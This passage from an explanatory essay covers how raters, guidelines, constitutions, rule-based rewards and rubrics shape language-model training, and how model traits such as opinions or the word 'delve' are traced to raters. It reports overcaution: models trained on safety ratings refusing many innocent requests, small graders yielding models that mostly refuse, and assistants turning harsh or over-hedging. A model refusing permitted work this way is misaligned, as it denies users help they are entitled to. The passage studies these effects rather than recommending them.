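That range depends partly on the list of principles, which includes one that puts the common good above individual rights and another that puts individual liberty above collective welfare. Researchers had written these statements to start a public debate, not as consistent guidelines.

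The table gives results for Anthropic's data. The Llama and Mistral models are small open models that Buyl and colleagues trained themselves.

| Judge | Arbitrariness | Discrepancy with the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 28.9% | 0% |
| Llama reward model trained on the ratings | 21.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama language model before RLHF | 66.1% | 69.0% |
| Llama language model after RLHF | 67.3% | 71.2% |
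| Mistral reward model trained on the ratings | 22.9% | 20.5% |
| Mistral language model before RLHF | 8.0% | 39.1% |
| Mistral language model after RLHF | 9.1% | 43.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 35.1% |

"Arbitrariness" is a harsh name for the raters' 28.9%, because they had never seen the 21 principles. Anthropic had let them use their own sense of harm. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) interprets arbitrary judgements as misreading or ignoring the text, but that can only apply to raters who had a text to read. The figure combines the raters' mistakes, GPT-4o's mistakes and any reasons the principles don't cover. On the Peking University data, it was 14.4% for overall preference. GPT-4o's own score is low because it was compared with its own judgements of the principles.

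When principles conflicted, raters most often sided with those against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom. This ranking probably partly reflects the task, because these workers were looking for harm. Raters asked to judge helpfulness might have reversed it.

The reward models learned the raters' priorities fairly well. Of the 210 possible pairs of the 21 principles, the Llama reward model ordered only about 30 differently from the raters. The Llama language model differed on about 145 pairs before RLHF and about 150 afterwards. Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may fail to pass raters' priorities on to the language model.

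Their test doesn't fully support this conclusion, because they asked the language models to choose between two ready-made answers, whereas RLHF mainly changes which answers a model writes. A model might write the answers raters prefer and still be poor at choosing between answers. The result is a clearer reason not to assume that a model will judge as raters would if it replaces them. GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek resembled one another, mostly giving high priority to democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views.

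### Constitutional AI

Anthropic replaced some of its raters with a model in 2022. Bai and colleagues wanted to train an assistant without human labels for harm, and have it decline harmful requests and explain why. They began with a model that had learned from raters only to be helpful.

In the first stage, this model answered prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and it often complied. It was then told to criticise its answer under one of 16 principles, picked at random, and to rewrite it. It did this four times for each prompt. A fresh model, trained only to continue text, then learned to imitate the rewritten answers.

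In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model received both answers with one of the principles and estimated the probability that each was better. Under one principle, the better answer was the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. These probabilities were used as labels to train a reward model, and the rest of the training was standard RLHF.

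People still did much of the work. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts, and a model wrote the rest. The reward model was trained on 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness by raters and 182,831 comparisons of harm by the feedback model, so people supplied about 43% of the comparisons. The panicking speaker's request isn't harmful, so it would still have gone to raters. The researchers wrote the principles and the sample judgements shown to the feedback model. They call their choice of principles ad hoc and say that a wider group should revise them.

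The feedback model had to identify what a wise and polite person would say, and training could magnify its tendencies. If training went on too long, the assistant became harsh with users who made harmful requests, or it added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction.

They also limited how strongly the feedback model could prefer an answer. When it wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, so they raised any below 40% to 40% and lowered any above 60% to 60%. Suppose the model gives one answer a 95% chance of being better. Without the limit, that answer has a lead in reward of about 2.9, and with the penalty β at 0.5, training would multiply its odds by 361. Reducing 95% to 60% cuts the lead to about 0.4 and the factor to 2.25, even though the principle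 and the feedback model's choice stay the same.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm. But they had new instructions to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones, and the human labels predated those instructions. The test therefore compared new instructions with old ones as well as a model with human raters.

One argument for the method is that people can read and debate a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) contrasts a constitution's clear principles with "opaque choices by crowdworkers". But the text of a principle doesn't show how a feedback model will interpret it. Mu and colleagues object that an instruction to choose the less harmful answer leaves the model to decide what harm is. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. It also cited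 earlier work in which a few general principles made models relatively harmless, while specific ones gave finer control.

### A constitution from the public

Because a model applies the constitution instead of human raters, researchers can change who writes it and keep the rest of the training the same. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) did this with 1,002 American adults. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company couldn't balance it by race. The researchers also excluded people who hadn't heard of generative AI, because a trial without that filter had produced poor data.

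Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The researchers began with 21 example statements of their own, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Buyl and colleagues later used these 21 as their list of principles.

The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or unintelligible statements, which left 275. They also dropped some that training on a constitution couldn't achieve, such as one that AI should report illegal activity.

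They then selected statements that had support across different groups. Software sorted participants by their votes into two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the other:

score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to pass. If 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree, the score is 0.69 and the statement fails, although about 88% of all participants support it. If 86% of each group agree, the score is 0.74 and the statement passes with 86% support overall.

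*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly fair because the formula lets a large minority block a statement. But the formula protects only minorities that the software recognises as a group, and here there were just two groups. A few dozen people with an unusual need would have had almost no effect on either group's share.

Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers set the threshold by taking the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. Matching the number made the two texts easier to compare and reduced the risk that training would fail. The researchers then merged similar statements by hand. One resulting principle is to provide help and information "in the most thoughtful, truthful and honest manner".

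Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public model showed less bias across nine social dimensions on BBQ, which tests whether models rely on stereotypes when answering questions. The two models performed equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness, and harmlessness. On contentious topics, the public model was more likely to reframe the matter positively than to refuse.

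Changing who writes the constitution can therefore alter a model's behaviour, although most measured abilities stayed the same. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. The experiment also does not fully separate the public's influence from that of the researchers, who wrote the opening statements, decided what was relevant, set the threshold and edited the final text.

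### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI used a long list of small questions instead of a short constitution. Mu and colleagues started with a policy that defined unsafe requests and how a model should respond to each kind. They broke the policy into propositions that are true or false of an answer, such as whether it contains a short apology, refuses, or judges the user. Rules then ranked the combinations. For a request the model should refuse, a brief apology and refusal ranked first, a refusal with a lecture ranked lower, and a harmful answer ranked last.

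During training, a language model called the grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The rule-based reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities, which the researchers added to the reward from an ordinary reward model trained on raters' judgements of helpfulness:

total reward = raters' reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + ...

Here φ (phi) is mainly the grader's probability that one proposition is true, and w is its weight. A program chose the weights so that the total reward ranked example answers in the order set by the rules.

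Someone who writes a rule can therefore override raters without changing any of their labels. Suppose raters prefer the blunt answer to the panicking speaker in 68% of comparisons, which gives it a reward lead of about 0.75. An engineer adds the proposition "acknowledges the user's feelings" with a weight of 2, and the grader assigns it a probability of 90% for the warm answer and 10% for the blunt one. That adds 1.8 to the warm answer's reward and 0.2 to the blunt one's, so the warm answer now leads by about 0.85. With β at 0.5, training now multiplies the odds of the warm answer by more than 5, whereas without the proposition it would have multiplied the odds of the blunt one by about 4.5.

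The researchers labelled only 518 answers for the safety rules themselves, and used them to improve the grader's instructions. To compare three large models, members of the team judged the models' answers without knowing which model had written each one.

| Training data | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
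| Helpfulness and raters' safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is an average that falls sharply if either percentage is low. The raters' safety data produced the safest model but made it refuse so many innocent requests that its F1 score was lower than that of the model trained without safety data. These results came after the researchers had corrected the missing refusals.

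The judges knew the policy extremely well, so the test measured how closely each model followed the rules as the guideline writers understood them. It doesn't show that the public would have preferred the same model. It is still the right test for a company that wants its policy applied, and the rule-based approach passed it with far fewer human labels.

The grader's quality strongly affected how the trained model behaved. The largest grader was right about 94% of the time on the researchers' labelled answers, and the smallest about 44%. With small graders, the trained model mostly learned to refuse. Mu and colleagues warn that moving judgements from people to a model could magnify the model's biases, and they suggest combining the method with human data. They also expect the method to work less well for tasks such as essay writing, where quality is hard to divide into simple rules.

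### Deliberative alignment

In both methods, the trained model learned from labels or scores, not from the text of the instructions used to produce them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the text itself to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The company used this method for o1 and related models.

OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gave a reasoning model prompts with the relevant parts of its safety policy, and collected answers whose reasoning referred to that policy. A reward model with access to the policy filtered out poor examples. OpenAI removed the policy from the prompts in the remaining examples and trained the helpful model on them, so that it learned to recall and apply the rules without being shown them. OpenAI then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the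 same reward model to score its answers.

People wrote the policy, but no rater wrote or labelled the safety answers. A model still had to interpret the policy at each step. In OpenAI's example, a user who wants to avoid the police sends an encoded request for an untraceable way to take payments for a pornographic website. The model reasons that running such a site may be legal but that hiding from the police suggests a crime, calls the request "disallowed or borderline disallowed", and refuses. A rater applying the same policy would have had to make the same inference about the user's intentions.

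OpenAI reports that o1 resisted attempts to get around its rules better than GPT-4o and two rival models did, and refused fewer innocent requests. These models differed in much more than their safety training, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from teaching o1 the policy.

### Rubrics and the people who write them

Since 2025, researchers have extended written criteria to many more kinds of task by giving each prompt its own rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal and colleagues, has a language model write the rubric from a reference answer, which is an ideal but not necessarily complete response. The model must give each criterion a weight and label it as essential, important, optional, or a pitfall. Facts and safety checks are essential, while style is generally optional.

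The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for problems that have a right answer works better than either alone. Rubrics can also penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses specialists to guide the rubrics.

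A criterion's category can matter as much as the criterion itself. Suppose a rubric for the panicking speaker gives 5 points for suggesting practice and 3 for suggesting rest, and the reward is the share of available points earned. Both answers earn these points, but only the warm one reassures the user.

| Category of "reassures the user" | Warm answer | Blunt answer | Effect on the odds of the warm answer, with β at 0.1 |
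|---|---|---|---|
| Optional, 1 point | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 | Multiplied by about 3 |
| Essential, 5 points | 13 of 13 | 8 of 13 | Multiplied by about 47 |

A model writing a rubric under instructions like those in *Rubrics as Rewards* would probably class reassurance as style and make it optional. The person who wrote the instructions would then have limited how much warmth could count, perhaps without thinking about distressed users. A warm reference answer would make the model more likely to include reassurance in the rubric. If a model also grades the answers, its habits affect the result again when it judges what counts as reassuring.

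When specialists write the rubrics, raters set the criteria themselves. Each criterion applies to every answer a model gives to the prompt, even after the specialist has left, whereas a preference comparison covers only two answers.

HealthBench, a public evaluation of how models handle health conversations, uses criteria from physicians. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped develop it, and their rubrics cover 5,000 conversations.

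Leading models doubled their average score within a year, but their worst-case performance was still about a third lower than their average. They remained unreliable at recognising emergencies and asking for missing information. A developer that chose between models by average score could overlook failures that the physicians considered urgent.

Whoever recruits the specialists influences the criteria by choosing who writes them. With 262 physicians across 60 countries, the average is fewer than five per country, and an uneven spread would leave some countries with only one or two. A criterion that directs users to an American emergency number would repeat the suicide hotline mistake.

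Someone must also combine the specialists' criteria, which may involve merging similar ones, removing contradictions and adjusting the weights. Any of these edits can discard a specialist's judgement, just as OpenAI's researchers dropped some participants' views when they shortened the public's criteria. Deleting one criterion from a prompt's rubric removes it from the score of every answer to that prompt, whereas deleting one comparison from a dataset of 160,000 has almost no effect.

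## What trained models reveal about their raters

Outsiders who can't see a developer's guidelines or ratings can still examine the finished model. If its opinions or vocabulary resemble those of a particular group, members of that group may have rated its answers. But a resemblance can have other causes, and it sometimes appears even in models whose preference data came from another AI model.

### Opinions before and after feedback training

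In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys to nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Some had only been trained to continue text, while others had also been trained on human feedback. The researchers compared the probability each model gave to each answer with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

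Their score measures how far probability would have to move along the scale of answers to make the two sets of answers match:

score = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

N is the number of possible answers. If a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", a group that always chooses the first scores 0.67 against a model that always chooses the second, and 0 against a model that always chooses the fourth. The researchers averaged the scores over all the questions.

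The original models most resembled moderates, people with low incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to liberal, well-educated, well-paid and nonreligious people. The table compares davinci, one of OpenAI's original models, with text-davinci-003, a later one trained with RLHF.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
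| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The later model resembled every group in the table less closely, including liberals. On most questions it gave one answer a probability above 99%, and real groups are rarely so united. Suppose 60% of liberals and 40% of conservatives answer yes to a question. A model split evenly between yes and no scores 0.90 with both groups. One that says yes 99% of the time scores 0.61 with liberals and 0.41 with conservatives, so it looks more liberal but resembles neither group well. A small penalty β could produce this pattern by turning a modest majority among raters into a near-certain answer.

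Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's models matched the InstructGPT raters, many of whom were young and had degrees. They warned that this doesn't identify the raters of the models they tested, because OpenAI had not published that information. Other results weaken the link further. AI21's feedback-trained model gave answers much like those of the original models. All nine models, including those that had no raters, matched people over 65 poorly, so a shortage of older raters can't be the whole reason. The survey covered only Americans, so it couldn't show whether a model had picked up the opinions of the Filipinos and Bangladeshis among the InstructGPT raters.

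### Dialects, languages and countries

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, looked beyond the United States. They tested four small chat models, the original models these were trained from, and most of the versions in between. People had supplied the preference comparisons for only one of the four chat models, Meta's Llama 2 Chat, while GPT-4 had supplied them for the rest.

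One study compared Llama 2's answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Before post-training, the model's answers were 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerians' answers than to Americans'. Afterwards, they were 3.5 points closer to Americans'. The gap in favor of Americans also grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points relative to Jordanians and from 1.4 to 3.1 points relative to Chinese respondents, with no significant change for Germany or Australia.

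The three models trained on GPT-4's judgements showed similar trends, so a shift towards American opinion is poor evidence that Americans compared the answers. GPT-4 may have passed on the preferences of its own raters or guideline authors, but the shift could also come from the written demonstrations each model imitated first.

Training on demonstrations improved one model's accuracy more for American English than for Nigerian or Indian English. In the experiment, models read transcripts of a game in which one player hints at a secret word, and had to name the word. The players spoke one of the three dialects. The original models named the word about 5% to 8% of the time in every dialect. After one of them learned from demonstrations, its accuracy rose by 29.3 points for American players, 20.3 for Nigerian players and 15.2 for Indian players. Preference training then changed its accuracy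 much less. Someone who tested only the finished model might blame the raters who compared answers for a gap that existed before preference training.

Some effects were accidents that neither raters' tastes nor their guidelines explain. Tülu 2's developers meant to train it, one of the four chat models, in English, but about 13% of its demonstrations were in other languages, and it improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested.

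Ryan and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train a chat model called Starling. They took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. Its ranking closely followed Americans' opinions in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the Starling language model ranked countries much as its original model did, not as the reward model did. The researchers suggest that the training prompts included hardly any questions like these. If so, the choice of prompts kept this preference from reaching the chatbot, probably unintentionally.

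These models are now several generations old. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that 21 models leaned the same way. Shared vendors could explain this, but so could similar pretraining text or models learning from one another's answers.

### The dispute over "delve"

The best-known attempt to trace a chatbot's habit to its raters concerns the word "delve." In spring 2024 the writer Paul Graham said that the word was a sign of ChatGPT when it appeared in an email from a stranger, and TheCable, a Nigerian news site, reported that many Nigerians objected. Pulse Nigeria quoted a reply from the novelist Elnathan John, who considered "delve" a basic word.

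The journalist Alex Hern then suggested that "delve" might come from raters in countries such as Nigeria, an idea the programmer Simon Willison summarised on his blog (Willison 2024). AI companies often hire people in these countries, where wages are low and many people speak excellent English. If formal Nigerian English uses "delve" more than American English does, Nigerian raters might have favoured answers that contained it.

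In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) analysed 26.7 million scientific abstracts and found that "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. In abstracts they generated with ChatGPT-3.5, the rate was 183 per million. They identified 21 words with this pattern, including "intricate" and "underscores". These words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and older abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so pretraining on those kinds of text doesn't explain why ChatGPT uses them so often.

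The link to Nigeria is weaker. Juzek and Ward searched collections of English from around the world and found no country where the 21 words were especially common. But most of these collections have only about a million words, so a difference in a rare word can easily fail to show up. *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) found that forms of "delve" were four times as common in a Nigerian collection as in an American one, with 5 in about 400,000 word pairs compared with 22 in 7 million. However, one writer could account for all five Nigerian uses.

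Even at that rate, Nigerian writers would use the word about 12 times per million, whereas ChatGPT-3.5 used its forms about 218 times per million in abstracts. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because abstracts are a special kind of writing. Still, the gap is too large for raters to have simply passed on their own vocabulary, and training would have had to magnify their preference many times over.

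The known facts about OpenAI's early workforce don't support the theory either. None of the InstructGPT raters who gave a nationality was Nigerian or Kenyan, and Sama's workers in Kenya labelled text for a filter. Later raters, whom OpenAI has not described, might fit it better.

Word choice also changed quickly between models. When Juzek and Ward repeated their test with the newer GPT-4o mini, "delves" had fallen from 183 uses per million to 23, while "underscores" had risen from 60 to 1,049. A fixed difference between Nigerian and American English can't explain these opposite shifts. OpenAI may have intervened, or raters may have grown tired of "delve".

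### Testing raters' taste in words

In their first experiment on raters, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the 21 words. The result was inconclusive. Participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the opening sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with a better design. They gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 the first halves of about 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. One version had only been trained to continue text, and the other had also been through post-training, including preference training. The post-trained version used "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the other version, and "nuanced" 51 times, compared with less than once.

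The researchers then generated hundreds of abstracts for each of 50 papers and picked 30 pairs of similar length, in which one abstract contained many of the words that had become more common and the other contained few. They recruited 400 people from poorer countries where English is widely used, 90% in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia, to choose between the abstracts. After removing careless or hurried participants, they had 4,039 choices, and 52.4% favoured the abstract with more of these words.

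This result is less certain than it seems. The main test assumes that the choices are independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. A second analysis accounts for differences between people and between texts, but its reported significance is for a comparison with 0% rather than with the 50% expected from guessing. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so there may be no real preference.

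If the 52.4% figure is right, it corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.1. With β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the wordier abstract by about 2.6. That is a real effect, but much smaller than the 29-fold rise in the use of "underscore". The comparison is loose, because the experiment tested whole texts and both texts in each pair came from the post-trained model. Still, it suggests that a slight preference for certain words could produce such a rise only with very strong amplification or a contribution from another part of training.

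Together, the two papers make a good case that post-training, rather than pretraining text, creates much of the overuse, but they give weaker evidence that raters' choices are the cause. They provide almost no evidence about nationality, because the 2025 experiment had no American or British participants to compare with the Africans. The experiment also didn't test "delve", since the researchers had removed every abstract that contained it. Juzek and Ward leave open whether raters' age, dialect or location matters, or whether anyone skimming an unfamiliar text would take such words as a sign of quality.

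Researchers could make the missing comparison simply by showing the same pairs to Nigerians and Americans. To have a good chance of detecting a difference as small as 52.4% versus 50%, they would need roughly 6,800 usable choices from each group, and more if each person made many of the choices.

Chooi also looked for the effect of nationality by comparing Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, with Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. In March 2024, Scale AI's platform Remotasks cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan. If Meta used Scale AI's raters, Nigerians could have worked on Llama 2 but probably not on Llama 3.1. The table gives the distance between each model's word pairs and those in the two collections, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

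| Model | From Nigerian English, before and after post-training | From American English, before and after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.6913, 0.6946 | 0.7062, 0.7128 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.6915, 0.7091 | 0.7064, 0.7224 |

Post-training moved Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 away from both Nigerian and American English. Llama 2 moved further from American English, while Llama 3.1 did the opposite. Llama 2 also came to avoid contractions such as "it's", which fits the formal style that many Nigerians learn at school.

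The differences are small, and the collections contain different kinds of writing. Even the original models, trained largely on American web pages, were closer to the Nigerian collection, which suggests that the type of text affects the measure. Meta may also have changed its guidelines or demonstrations between the two releases, and some of the ratings for Llama 3.1 could predate the closure. The later model used "delve" more often than Llama 2 did, though Chooi found too few cases to draw a conclusion.

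Llama 2's opinions moved away from those of Nigerians and towards those of Americans, while its style may have moved slightly the other way. Rater guidelines could explain the difference if they covered controversial topics in detail but contractions only briefly, though nobody outside Meta can check this.

### Audits of preference data and reward models

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by studying the ratings directly. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns a set of preference comparisons into short written principles that explain them, then tests how well AI models can reproduce the raters' choices by following those principles. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), by Movva, Milli and colleagues, similarly learns readable descriptions of preference data, and *From Weights to Words* (2026) does the same for preference models.

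Such a description can reveal a pattern that nobody intended. If raters mostly chose the warm answer to the user panicking about a presentation, an audit might return the principle "prefer the answer that reassures the user". But the principle would be the same whether the raters liked warmth or had instructions to reward it.

Other patterns come from what raters fail to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Raters preferred assertive answers, and assertiveness distorted their judgement of errors. Overall preference scores also underweighted factual mistakes and inconsistency. The paper reports preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive as a result.

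An assertive model doesn't have to come from raters in an assertive culture, because people everywhere may be swayed by confidence. If they are, recruiting raters in another country wouldn't make the model less assertive. But guidelines can counteract this tendency, and even overcorrect it, if Ouyang and colleagues were right that their instructions helped make InstructGPT hedge too much.

A reward model can also have preferences that no rater expressed. Developers usually build it from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. In earlier work from 2025, Christian and colleagues had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". One built on Llama favoured "Freedom", although the same developer had trained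 both on the same preference data.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models with 54 prompts. Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. The difference was medium-sized and also appeared in the original Llama and Gemma models, before any preference training. When the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference was hard to remove.

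In this case, the chatbot's preference for freedom over love came from the original model, though someone who knew only about the preference might have guessed that its raters were individualistic Americans. Reward models normally score whole answers, however, and a bias in single words may matter less when the answers differ in many other ways.

### Telling the causes apart

Any trace in a finished model has at least five possible causes: the pretraining text, the raters' taste, the guidelines, the prompts and candidate answers that raters saw, and later training such as AI feedback or automatic checks. For each pair of causes, the table lists a comparison that would tell them apart.

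| Possible causes | Comparison that would separate them | Can outsiders make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining or rater taste | Train different original models on the same ratings, then one original model on different groups' ratings | Yes, with open models and public or new ratings |
| Pretraining or guidelines | Train one original model on ratings under opposite guidelines | Yes, with guidelines they write themselves |
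| Pretraining or prompts and answers | Train one original model on the same raters' choices among different sets of answers | Yes, with new ratings |
| Rater taste or guidelines | Change the raters and the guidelines separately while keeping the answers | Yes for new ratings, but not for the developer's |
| Rater taste or prompts and answers | Show the same raters a wider range of answers | Yes, with new ratings |
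| Guidelines or prompts and answers | Reverse the guidelines while keeping the prompts and answers | Only with guidelines and answers of their own, unless the developer publishes both |
| Later training or any of the other four | Test the model just before and just after the later training | Only if the developer releases both versions |

Outsiders can make most of these comparisons on a small scale, but a new experiment would show only what could have influenced a particular commercial model. If Nigerian raters turned out to favour "delve" and American raters didn't, Nigerian raters could have caused ChatGPT's frequent use of the word. Whether they did would still depend on how many of them OpenAI had hired and the guidelines it gave them.

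Working backwards from the model is harder, even when both its original and trained versions are public. Rearranging the formula for the best attainable model gives the difference in reward that training implies:

r(A) − r(B) = β × [ln(π(A) / π(B)) − ln(π₀(A) / π₀(B))]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. An outsider can measure everything in the square brackets but usually doesn't know β. Suppose the original model was four times as likely to write the blunt answer to the panicking speaker as the warm one, and the trained model is 2.25 times as likely to write the warm one. Then training has multiplied the odds of the warm answer by 9.

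| β | Implied lead in reward | Implied share of raters who prefer warmth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 55% |

Raters who nearly all liked warmth could therefore produce the same chatbot as raters who were almost evenly divided on it. The calculation also attributes the whole change to preference training, though demonstrations may have caused part of it.

To explain a trait in one of its own models, a developer would need the ratings with an ID for each rater, the guidelines then in force, all the candidate answers, and saved versions of the model from each stage. Outsiders come closest to having these records with open models, but they can often learn little about human raters from them. For example, Tülu 2's preference data is public, but GPT-4 made the judgements in it. Llama 2 Chat did learn from human raters, but Meta released neither their ratings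 nor the version of the model from just before training on those ratings. NVIDIA's public dataset does contain human ratings, which outsiders can use to train their own models.
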